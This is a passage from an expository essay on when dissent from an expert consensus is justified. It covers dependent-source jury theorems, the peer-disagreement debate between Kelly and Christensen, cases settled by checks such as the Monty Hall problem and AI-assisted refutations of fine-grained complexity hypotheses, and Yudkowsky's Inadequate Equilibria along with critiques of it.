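The decline occurs only if the common cause produces more agreement than honest judgment would. It is permanent only if the common cause makes the experts completely insensitive to the truth. In another of Gunn and colleagues' examples, a laboratory repeatedly tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and a rare manufacturing process can make the test useless. If the process only made the test less accurate, a long run of positive results would first lower confidence that the pot was British and then raise it again towards certainty.

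A few holdouts can make a consensus more convincing. Suppose the common cause makes each of the twelve experts 90 percent likely to endorse H, instead of certain to. Unanimity then favours H by about 5.6 to 1, while a ten-to-two split favours it by about 24 to 1, because the split is better evidence than unanimity that the experts are judging for themselves.

### What the theorems prove

The Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority verdict. That probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

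The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why independence is hard to secure. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have read the same reports, learned the same concepts or used the same methods. If one such voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

One can try to restore independence by holding these common causes fixed. Once we know exactly what every expert has read and been taught, one expert's mistake provides no further information about another's. But some reading and teaching is misleading, and experts who share it are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's assumption that they are usually right. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann therefore proved a theorem with a weaker assumption, roughly that conditions help the experts more often than they mislead them. Larger groups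 are still more reliable under this assumption, but only up to a limit, which is the probability that conditions favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. If conditions are favourable 85 percent of the time, neutral 10 percent and misleading 5 percent, even an enormous group will be right only 90 percent of the time.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, model the case where the common cause is the evidence itself. Each juror sees the same evidence and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to match the ideal interpretation but cannot correct for misleading evidence, such as, in their example, an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. If the evidence points to the truth 90 percent of the time, whether the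 defendant is guilty or innocent, then a unanimous guilty vote favours guilt by at most 9 to 1. Twelve jurors who each interpret the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time practically reach that limit, so more jurors would add almost nothing.

In Dietrich and List's model the weight of unanimity levels off, whereas in the line-up model it falls. Dietrich and List assume that misleading evidence makes jurors no more unanimous than good evidence does, so unanimity is no sign that the evidence is bad. The limit also suggests that a dissenter might have an advantage if they have evidence the experts haven't used. If infection-control specialists in 2020 were mostly interpreting the same literature, their number added little to its strength, and adding more specialists could not cancel the evidence of a physicist who had measurements from outside it.

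C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly credible, as long as each witness is at least slightly credible alone. Laurence BonJour replied that no individual credibility is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, later proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. They showed that if each report alone provides no support, and the reports are independent given whether the story is true, their agreement provides no support either. Huemer has since questioned those definitions. Olsson adds in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) that agreement among witnesses who depend entirely on one another provides no support, while partial dependence only weakens the support.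 A dissenter who says "they are all copying one another" therefore has to show how much copying there is.

Statisticians can express this as a smaller number of independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, study estimates whose errors are correlated. In a simple case, n equally accurate sources, with correlation ρ between the errors of every pair, are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, twelve experts are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number above four. In Lewis's model, averaging a hundred independent guesses reduced the error to about a tenth of that of a single guess, but if the guesses had this correlation, averaging would reduce it only to about half.

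All of these calculations need some estimate of how much the experts depend on one another. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study how to decide without one. They prove that when there are two possible states of the world and two actions to choose between, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff relies on a single source and ignores the rest. This strategy guards against the worst possible correlation, so a person who has some idea of how the experts formed their views can usually do better.

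Getting such an idea is hard, partly because different kinds of dependence have different effects. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer and sources with a shared background. They note that dependence sometimes makes evidence stronger. In one of their examples of shared evidence, two friends predict a storm. If each has seen a separate weather report, hearing both friends raises the probability of a storm from 50 to 82 percent. If they have seen the same report, it rises to 76 percent, still higher than the 68 percent that one friend alone would justify.

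When a third friend, Danny, hears from the other two and passes on a single prediction, we can no longer use the standard Bayesian method to work out how much their shared source matters. We have to decide beforehand how much weight Danny's word deserves in each case. Someone who learns of a consensus from a textbook or an official statement has the same problem, because somebody else has already combined the experts' opinions and may have counted the same evidence many times.

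## Can an argument about the question itself justify dissent with no error theory?

Strong enough reasons about the question itself can outweigh a consensus, but the dissenter has to judge how strong they are, often in disagreement with experts who have examined the same reasons. Under Christensen's independence principle, the dissenter can't settle who has judged the argument better by going over it again. Several writers think this principle is too demanding, and that a person who has understood the question correctly may sometimes dissent without explaining why the experts are wrong.

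### Being right about the evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly took the boldest position in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005), arguing that if two people have the same evidence and only one has assessed it correctly, that person may keep their belief and the other should give way. Adam Elga named this the "right reasons" view. Under it, an aerosol scientist who had read the physics correctly in March 2020 would have been entitled to disregard any specialist who had misread it.

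Christensen's worry about laypeople who dismiss a whole field does not strictly apply here, since the view justifies dissent only when the dissenter has assessed the evidence correctly. But people who have assessed it badly usually can't tell, so anyone who tries to follow the view will dismiss the experts whenever their own assessment seems correct to them.

Kelly later retreated in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), which imagines a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture alone. A colleague examines the proof with great care and declares it unsound. Three more colleagues, whom she approaches separately, reach the same verdict, and eventually so does the whole profession. The proof is in fact sound, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain of it. Even the first rejection has to count for something. If she could ignore it,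 she would be just as confident when she approached the second colleague, could ignore that rejection too, and so on through the entire profession.

On his revised "total evidence" view, what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' reactions to it. A sound proof is about as strong as a single piece of evidence can be, so one sceptical colleague shouldn't lower her confidence much. Many sceptical colleagues should, because independent opinions add up while the strength of the proof stays the same.

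Kelly and Christensen still disagree about how much the first-order evidence counts. Suppose it supports a probability of 0.2, and one peer correctly arrives at 0.2 while another arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, as though the evidence no longer mattered. Kelly thinks the first peer should stay below 0.5. Christensen agrees that an onlooker should be below 0.5, since the onlooker has the evidence plus one opinion on each side. But he argues that the first peer can't use her own opinion to check her reasoning, so the other's dissent should move her more than it would move the onlooker, to about 0.5. The second peer has a further reason to go lower, because he misread the evidence.

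Philosophers also disagree about how to handle disagreement. Brian Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that well-qualified people reject the rule of giving a peer's opinion equal weight. Anyone who follows the rule should therefore be less than certain of it, and Weatherson argues that the rule then gives incoherent advice in many cases. Kelly was at least consistent when he wrote in 2005 that other people's rejection of his thesis gave him no good reason to doubt it.

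The dispute between Kelly and Christensen matters less than it seems to for someone who faces a large consensus, because Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent experts will overwhelm the first-order evidence. He makes an exception for experts who have not judged independently, and quotes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Kelly concludes that a student who believes something because a teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. A dissenter who uses this exception is no longer arguing from the question alone, because the exception concerns how the experts acquired their belief. The argument is still not an error theory, because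 the teachers may have been right.

### Trusting oneself

Richard Foley's 2001 defence of sticking to one's own view, which Christensen discusses, starts from the claim that nobody can do without some basic trust in their own faculties. Other people's faculties are similar, he argued, so their opinions deserve some initial credit too. But an opinion loses that credit when it conflicts with one's own, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable."

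Foley limits when one may dismiss another person's opinion. He makes an exception for people whom one has special reason to think better placed to judge, and he recommends suspending belief when one knows the other person is equally well placed. The exception covers experts almost by definition. Foley's position therefore helps someone who disagrees with a stranger, but it doesn't help the aerosol scientist's neighbour, who knew that infection-control specialists were better informed than he was.

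Yudkowsky gives more practical advice in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He says people should spend most of their thinking on the question itself, such as what is happening to Japan's interest rates, rather than on how reliable they and the authorities are. When they do compare themselves with the authorities, they should be even-handed and use everything they know. He objects to epistemic modesty because he thinks it requires people to ignore most of what they know about themselves. Someone who has studied cognitive biases and practised correcting for them would have to describe himself merely as a person who thinks he reasons well, and assume he is as fallible as the average person who thinks so.

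Yudkowsky objects that this kind of reasoning proves too much. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, someone who considered only that statistic would have to conclude that she has a one-in-three chance of being asleep right now. Yudkowsky is also untroubled if a crackpot could defend himself in the same words as a sensible dissenter. He cites a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code, and he thinks that no rules for reasoning will make it hard to reason badly either.

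The dream example is a good objection to a rule that forbids people to use what they know about themselves, but neither Lewis nor Christensen defends such a rule. Whether studying biases makes a person more accurate about economics is a factual question that a record of predictions could help answer. Yudkowsky himself treats a person's record as evidence of their accuracy. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and advised him to improvise one. The lesson failed, and he became reluctant to disagree with her when she had already heard his reasons.

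His advice about effort is easier to accept than his conclusion about belief. An economist can spend all day studying interest rates and still give most of the weight to her colleagues' forecasts when she has to bet.

### An answer larger than the bill

In a variant of Christensen's restaurant case, one friend calculates that each person's share of the bill is $43. The other, who is usually just as accurate, gets $450, which is more than the whole bill. It seems plainly right for the first friend to trust their own reasoning and dismiss the second figure, even with no idea how the other arrived at it.

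High confidence alone can't justify the dismissal. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers whose sum is entered in the draw. A man adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket, finds that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and is more than 99.9999 percent sure that the ticket lost. Then the friend adds them up and says she has won. Suppose each of them makes a mistake one time in a hundred, and a mistaken sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. The chance that the ticket would win was one in a million, but so was the chance that a mistaken sum would match the winning number. It is therefore about as likely that he made the mistake as that she did, and his confidence that the ticket lost should fall to about 50 percent.

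Christensen thinks the $450 case is different because checking whether a share exceeds the whole bill is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the first friend has no reason to think that the second made this check. The first friend could have said all this before seeing the bill, so he is relying on a fact about his reasoning and not on the reasoning itself, which Independence permits. Kelly reaches the same verdict with a simpler argument, that the size of the bill is such strong first-order evidence that the second friend's opinion hardly counts.

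In a harder variant, the friends again get $43 and $45, but each has apparently done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator. Christensen thinks the first friend may keep most of his confidence and suspect that "something screwy" has happened to the other. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that people make ordinary slips in mental arithmetic 20 times in a thousand, and that once in a thousand something odder happens, such as a joke or a bad reaction to a drug. The first friend knows that he isn't joking or drugged. That leaves 20 chances in a thousand that he is wrong and 21 that she is, so he should be only 51 percent confident that the mistake is hers. If careful checking reduces ordinary slips to one in a million, his chance of being wrong is one in a million and hers is 1,001 in a million, so he can be 99.9 percent confident.

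On Christensen's account, the first friend's suspicion is a very thin error theory. He discounts the second friend's answer because something odd has probably happened to her, though he can't say what. On Kelly's account, he needs no error theory at all. Either way, the strictest version of the demand, that nobody may dissent without a specific error theory, is too strong.

But specialists don't all play the same joke, so this reasoning would work against a whole field only if the specialists' errors had a common cause, named or unnamed. Christensen also observes that people virtually never disagree about beliefs formed by methods as reliable as these. If informed people have argued about something for years, probably neither side has such a method.

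### When the solution explains the mistake

Some arguments supply an error theory without any research into the people who disagree. The philosophers Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving consider a test that contains trick questions. A made-up example might ask for the chance that a die shows an even number or a prime. The answer is five in six, because three faces are even, three are prime, and the 2 is both. Someone who counts the 2 twice will get 100 percent. A solver who nearly made this mistake, and then hears an equally able friend answer "100 percent", can reasonably conclude that the friend made it.

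Arsenault and Irving conclude that Independence is false, because the solver uses her own reasoning about the die to dismiss the friend. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, replies by changing the test. Suppose the test also contains an equal number of questions on which the right answer looks like a trap. The solver and her friend have taken many such tests, and when she thinks she has avoided a trap that he fell into, he has been right as often as she has. She can reason about the die exactly as before and reach the same explanation of her friend's mistake, yet now she can't dismiss him. So in the original test, she was justified because people who seem to have spotted a trap there are usually right.

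Making the explanation more specific doesn't help. Christensen imagines arithmetic problems on which the usual mistake is forgetting to carry a 1. The solver can point to the exact step where her friend must have forgotten, but her friend can also point to a step where she must have forgotten. If they have been right equally often in such disputes, neither explanation is a reason to side with the person who gives it.

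Error theories that blame a misleading framing are often like the solution to a trick question, which also shows why people get it wrong. For example, the physics that refutes the official rule about droplets also shows where its followers would go wrong. How much this should have encouraged the aerosol scientist depends on how often people are right when they think they have found such a mistake in a profession's reasoning, and those people include cranks.

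Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, attacks Independence with a different example. A tenant keeps receiving letters for the previous occupant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, reasonably believes that Adams still lives in the apartment. Independence allows the tenant to discount Priscilla's opinion because the tenant has more evidence. But it seems to forbid her from citing that evidence, which is that only she and her roommate live there. Lord imagines a referee who lets the tenant say that she has more evidence, then blows a whistle as soon as she starts to list it.

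Christensen answers that deciding whether to trust one's own reasoning is a separate task from explaining the other person's mistake. Once the tenant has independent grounds for trusting her reasoning, she may use it for any purpose, including to explain Priscilla's mistake. If the same evidence could serve for both tasks, it could also do so for a weather forecaster who disagrees with a colleague who has the same data and an equally good record. Yet it seems wrong for the forecaster to dismiss the colleague just because he himself reads the data as pointing to rain. Likewise, dissenters can't use an error theory derived from their own arguments to show that those arguments deserve trust.

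Lord also tests a narrower principle that applies only between people with the same evidence. He rejects it because a professor marking an exam may point to the sentence a student has misread. He thinks a version restricted to epistemic peers is probably false as well. But in both of his examples, someone with more evidence or skill corrects someone with less. Most people who dissent from an expert consensus have less, like Priscilla and the student.

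The independence principle has proved hard to state exactly. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen suggests that people should treat themselves as measuring instruments. In his example, Alicia is 99 percent confident of a conclusion about some friends' birthdays when she learns that someone has slipped her a drug. The drug makes people reach wrong conclusions in such puzzles 30 percent of the time while they feel clear-headed. Her logic is flawless, but Christensen thinks her confidence should drop to about 70 percent, because people in her condition are right about that often. A dissenter can likewise ask how likely her claim is to be true, given that someone with her record reached it by this method and that the experts reject it. If the probability is still high, she needs no error theory.

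### Two disputes that a check settled

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine, answered a reader's question about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said that switching wins two times in three. She received about 10,000 letters. Most of them told her she was wrong, and close to 1,000 of those came from people with PhDs.

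The contestant's first choice is right one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, the car is behind one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick. The host has to open the one with the goat, so switching wins. This assumes that the host always reveals a goat and always offers the switch. If he opened one of those two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching would win only half the time.

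Vos Savant asked schools to play the game and count the results. In 300 games, switching should win about 200 times if she was right and about 150 times if her critics were. Chance would rarely shift either total by more than 20, so an afternoon of play could settle the matter. Classes tried it and reported that she was right, and some of the critics apologised. She didn't need to know why so many trained people had rejected her answer, though the argument suggests they were misled because two closed doors look equally likely to hide the prize. It also helped that few of her critics had worked on the problem before and that the statistician Steve Selvin had published the same answer in 1975, so the consensus against her was weaker than her critics' PhDs suggested.

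The second case involves a better-informed consensus. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. According to the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no method can lower these exponents by any fixed amount, however small. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, list both among the three main hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, the study of how much time solvable problems need.

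Researchers had shown that, if the hypotheses are true, many other problems also cannot be solved much faster. Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu (2018), in *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, wrote that the vast majority of such results rested on one of the same three hypotheses, and that the evidence for all three was only circumstantial. Nobody had counted how many specialists believed the hypotheses, but people seldom build so much of a field on assumptions they expect to fail.

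In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with a method that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and another that solves APSP in about n^2.9995. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had discovered the underlying algorithm. No experiment could have revealed the improvement, because on the exponents alone, a list would need roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new 3SUM method halved the work. Other specialists could check the result by reading the proof. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different and simpler algorithm for 3SUM, fully explained in about five pages.

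Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had co-written both earlier papers that relied on the hypotheses, gave the hypotheses up without needing an explanation of the field's mistake, though parts of one soon emerged. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that researchers had mostly used the known links between these problems to infer that other problems were hard. The same links could turn a fast algorithm for one problem into fast algorithms for the rest. Vassilevska Williams says she had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and that she and a student had tried the approach Claude later made work. These details help explain why the field missed the algorithm, but they don't make the proof more convincing.

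Checking a proof can even take the place of understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof that same month, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Apparently, no human had understood the proof at that point. Kelly's lone mathematician could now have her own proof verified this way. If it passed, and the formal statement matched her conjecture, she could disagree with her entire profession without knowing what her colleagues had misread.

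### Where no check exists

Most disputes with experts have no such check. Someone who argues that a minimum wage helps the poor, or that free will is compatible with determinism, can't run 300 games or give the argument to a computer. The argument may be excellent, but there is seldom a record of how often people are right when they find such arguments convincing, and equally able people have found opposing arguments just as convincing. The dissenter then needs some other difference from the experts, and an error theory is one of the few ways to show one.

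First-order reasons are still useful for such questions because they help determine who the experts are. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, when most people do. Such a person might reply that he defers only to members of the National Academy of Sciences, most of whom don't believe. But a believer can just as easily defer to priests. Choosing between the two groups requires thinking about religion long enough to see what kind of evidence bears on it.

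This isn't necessarily circular. To see that physicists were the people to ask about an atomic bomb, one had to know that its energy would come from splitting atomic nuclei, but not whether anyone could build it. Counting only the physicists who thought it possible as experts would be circular. The line can be hard to draw, since a person who has learned enough physics to choose the right experts has also learned part of the argument. But choosing them often takes very little knowledge. The neighbour in March 2020 couldn't check the aerosol scientist's calculations, but he could see that how long a small particle stays in the air of a room depends on airflow, and ask whether the people who wrote the official guidance had studied airflow.

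## How can bad incentives make a whole expert community wrong?

Even when nobody can check an answer directly, a dissenter can ask whether the institution behind it rewards people for being right. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky turns this question into a general theory of how experts fail together, starting with financial markets, where he thinks people try hardest to be right.

### Efficiency, exploitability and adequacy

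A price is efficient, relative to a particular person, if that person can't predict its average change, even though it may be about to move a long way. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15 and a 50 percent chance of not changing. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or zero, so someone who knows these odds still can't expect to gain by trading. Prices of heavily traded shares are close to efficient for most of us, because anyone who spots a predictable error can make money from it, and their trades shrink the error.

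A market is exploitable if somebody can profit from its mistakes, but some mistakes offer no profit. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices can only rise. Professional investors expect a fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later, as they could with a share. They can only decline to buy, so the optimists set the price. If a house were far too cheap, though, any of the investors could buy it. So the town should have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones.

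Adequacy extends the idea from prices to anything people value. For example, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply. Systemic inadequacy is when the arrangement of incentives and information keeps an institution from reaching a result its members could reach. An inadequate institution can still be very hard to exploit. Medical researchers may be neglecting a good treatment while competing fiercely for grants and journal space, and an outsider with the treatment would have to beat them at that competition to get a hearing. This is why Yudkowsky thinks a person can know better than an institution and still be unable to get rich or famous from it.

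### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky's longest illustration concerns infants who can't digest food and must be fed intravenously. For decades, American hospitals used a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. He quotes a comparison from a popular book on diet: among infants with liver damage, 18 of the 49 given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 given fish oil. In 2012, only one American hospital could provide the fish-oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. He groups the causes of such failures under three headings.

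One problem is that the people who decide don't bear the consequences. A large trial might have settled the matter, but whoever ran or funded it would have gained little, because prestigious journals reward discoveries more than confirmations. A hospital that saved more infants would not have attracted more patients, because most hospitals published no figures on how their patients fared, and patients chose the nearest one that took their insurance.

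Information may also fail to reach the people who decide. A doctor who understood the problem could warn officials, but they hear many warnings and can't easily tell which are justified. Yudkowsky compares this to what economists call the "lemons problem" in the used car market. If a sound car is worth $10,000 but buyers who fear hidden faults will pay only $8,000, owners of sound cars stop selling. The cars that remain are worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

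The third cause is a stable arrangement that no one can escape by acting alone. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is already making the best choice available given what everyone else is doing, but everyone may prefer a different equilibrium. Suppose a researcher and a funder each choose between a fashionable topic and a neglected disease. The payoffs here are invented, and the researcher's is listed first.

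| | Funder backs the fashionable topic | Funder backs the neglected disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher picks the fashionable topic** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Researcher picks the neglected disease** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

The researcher and the funder would both be better off working on the disease together. But if both are on the fashionable topic, a researcher who switches alone has no money and drops from 2 to 0, and a funder who switches alone has nobody to fund. The researcher can expect to gain by switching only if the chance that the funder will switch too is above two thirds, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. If funders were already eager to pay for work on the disease, one public-spirited researcher could solve the problem. Yudkowsky thinks lasting failures usually have at least two broken parts, which one person can't fix.

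### From bad behaviour to false belief

The researcher and the funder in this example both know that the disease deserves more attention. Criticising their choices therefore doesn't mean disagreeing with their beliefs, and an explanation of those choices is not an error theory in the sense used here. Much of Yudkowsky's book is about institutions that act badly even though their experts know better. One way to tell whether experts hold a false belief or are only responding to incentives is to find out what they choose for themselves. For example, a doctor who orders scans for fear of lawsuits, but wouldn't want one in the patient's place, has no false belief about scans.

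Incentives can lead to false beliefs by filtering the evidence that experts see. Suppose small studies find an effect half the time when it is real and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. A positive result from a study that would have been published either way favours the effect by 10 to 1. Now suppose twenty teams study the question, but only positive results help anyone's career, so the rest go unpublished. At least one positive result is almost certain to appear if the effect is real, but the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, if it isn't. Knowing that at least one positive result has been published then favours the effect by only about 1.6 to 1.

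Every team in this example may be honest. But specialists who read the same journals, and don't know about the unpublished studies, will all overrate the evidence in the same direction. Because the filter affects them all, it weakens a consensus far more than individual carelessness does. Yudkowsky adds that a researcher can't easily opt out. Hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals, and editors who ask for more confirmation than usual risk losing striking results to rival journals.

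False belief can also develop over a generation. If specialists who doubt a doctrine keep quiet to protect their careers, their students hear only from its defenders and may come to believe what some of their teachers repeated without believing.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's best-known example is Japanese monetary policy. He thought the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. He isn't an economist, but he had followed economists' blogs, especially Sumner's, and found their argument convincing. A friend asked how he could claim to know this, given that macroeconomic data are thin and Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population. Yudkowsky pointed to incentives. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors would earn no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who noticed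 the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it.

This argument makes the bank's opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the bank was wrong. Yudkowsky says that neither competence nor incompetence would have surprised him much, so he needed the economic argument to conclude that the bank was mistaken. The incentives also explain the alleged mistake poorly. We would expect governors with nothing to gain either way to give in when the government pressed them to create more money, yet Yudkowsky reports that they refused. Either something rewarded them for keeping money tight or they sincerely thought it was right, and only sincere belief would make this a case of expert error. Even then, the bank's view was not an expert consensus, since economists as prominent as Ben Bernanke had criticised its policy.

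In 2013 the bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline. He took this as a sign that the critics had been right.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from a drop during the global recession of the late 2000s. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, but Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The Bank of Japan did not achieve lasting inflation near its 2 percent target until at least 2022. Prices did jump in April 2014, but almost certainly because of a rise in sales tax.

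Some readers replied that the recommended policy had never been fully tried. Sumner and Yudkowsky wanted enough new money to raise inflation, and inflation hardly rose, so these readers considered their prediction untested. Barnett answered that if tight money had been costing Japan trillions, even a partial remedy should have had noticeable effects. Sumner still thought Kuroda's policy had helped, though "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive to him. He pointed to falling unemployment and the stock market's reaction, and noted that growth was harder to achieve because the working-age population was growing more slowly.

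Barnett doesn't claim that the bank was right to keep money tight, and says he doesn't strongly disagree with Sumner's general view. So Yudkowsky may well have chosen the right economists to follow. But he misdescribed the evidence that was supposed to vindicate them, and greatly overstated what it could show about the cost of the old policy. An outsider who sides with one group of experts has to judge the evidence as well as which group to trust.

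### More light

The other main example is the treatment of seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Yudkowsky's wife had a severe case. The usual treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp called a light box for about half an hour a day, hadn't helped her, but a winter in the Chilean sun had. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He searched for studies of the idea and found none, so he hung about 130 bulbs around their home at a cost of roughly $600. The bulbs gave about 2,000 lux (a measure of how brightly a surface is lit) for much of the day, and her depression mostly lifted.

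How much the lack of studies should have worried him depended on how adequate he thought medical research was. Suppose he gave the idea a 30 percent chance of working before he searched, and that a treatment that doesn't work never produces a report of success. If he would have found a report of a working treatment 95 percent of the time, finding nothing should have lowered his estimate to about 2 percent. If he would have found one only 30 percent of the time, his estimate should have dropped only to 23 percent. At $600, the experiment was worth trying even if it would probably fail.

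But researchers had done more than Yudkowsky supposed. Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg (2011), in *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light*, describe light rooms that Swedish researchers developed for treatment in the 1980s and 1990s. Patients sit together in a brightly lit room, usually at 1,500 to 6,000 lux, on ten consecutive mornings. Of 99 Swedish psychiatric departments that responded to a survey, 39 offered the treatment, and researchers had published trials of it in 1993 and 1995. Yudkowsky's treatment differed mainly in how long it lasted. Half an hour at a 10,000-lux light box comes to 5,000 lux-hours (intensity multiplied by time), while twelve hours at 2,000 lux comes to 24,000.

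Light room therapy had also done well in a controlled trial by then. *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) reports that researchers randomly assigned fifty adults with the disorder or a milder form of it to a light room or a three-week waiting list. Depression scores fell by at least half for 13 of the 24 people analysed in the treatment group and for none of the 24 on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so expectation may explain some of this difference. An earlier trial of 96 patients, summarised in *BioClock* (2025), compared bright light with dim light. After three weeks, 61 percent of patients who received 6,000-lux light for an hour and a half a day were in remission, but so were 32 percent of those who received dim light.

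Sandkühler and colleagues (2022) later tested a treatment much closer to Yudkowsky's idea. Their randomised trial with 62 participants compared a brightly lit room for six hours a day with a 10,000-lux light box for 30 minutes a day, and the two worked about equally well. If the groups were equal in size, a trial this small would more often than not miss an advantage of less than half a standard deviation, so the bright room could still be moderately better. Yudkowsky also hoped to help people for whom light boxes don't work, and similar averages are little evidence about them. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, plan to compare the light box with lamps whose parallel beams imitate sunlight.

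So whole-room lighting seems to be a reasonable treatment, but probably not a large improvement that the field had overlooked. Yudkowsky's experiment still wasn't a mistake, since it was cheap and his wife got better. It also didn't put him at odds with an expert consensus, because he had found no specialist who had tried all-day light and concluded that it didn't work.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson, reviewing the book for Overcoming Bias, called it "really two disconnected books". He highly recommended the larger one, which is about how institutions fail. That part supports Yudkowsky's claim that about once a year a reader might find a better answer for their own life than the best official advice. The light bulbs are an attempt to find one. Hanson has doubts about the smaller book, in which Yudkowsky encourages readers to pick sides when experts disagree, as he did over the Bank of Japan.

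Someone who acts for themselves can avoid the institution's incentives. A patient who tries a treatment at home doesn't need a grant, a publication or a promotion. But someone who chooses between two groups of economists has to judge which group reasons better, and both may work under similar incentives. Hanson points out that such a person must be better than the disputing experts, not just the general public, at recognising when their own judgment is unreliable. He finds no evidence in the book that studying probability and cognitive biases, as Yudkowsky has done, is a reliable sign of this ability, or a strong enough one to justify such large disagreements.

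Yudkowsky replies that choosing an expert is much easier than becoming one, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. That is true, but a spectator can look up the runners' times. Economists who disagree about monetary policy seldom have comparable records, so Yudkowsky had to watch for a while to see whose short-term predictions came true.

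Hanson offers one possible link between the two books. If high-status experts deny that their institutions are broken, and most people are reluctant to contradict them, those willing to be cynical may be right more often. He thinks this could sometimes justify siding with low-status experts against high-status ones. But it can't justify general confidence in picking sides, since Yudkowsky often sides with the high-status experts. Hanson also notes that people in many disputes consider themselves more sincere than their opponents, and most of them must be wrong.

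### Where the errors should be, and in which direction

Yudkowsky warns against the rule "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" because anyone can find a flaw in any institution. He rejects the cynical explanation that the infant deaths happened because parents don't really care, since it doesn't fit how parents behaved. Analyzing incentives is more useful when it predicts where experts will be wrong, and in which direction, before anyone looks at the disputed question.

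Errors should be rare where many people can spot them and profit from correcting them, as with the relative prices of heavily traded shares. They should be more common where a single body decides, where results come in slowly or not at all, and where a newcomer with a better method can't compete. Treatments that nobody can patent are likely to be neglected, since no company would recover the cost of a large trial.

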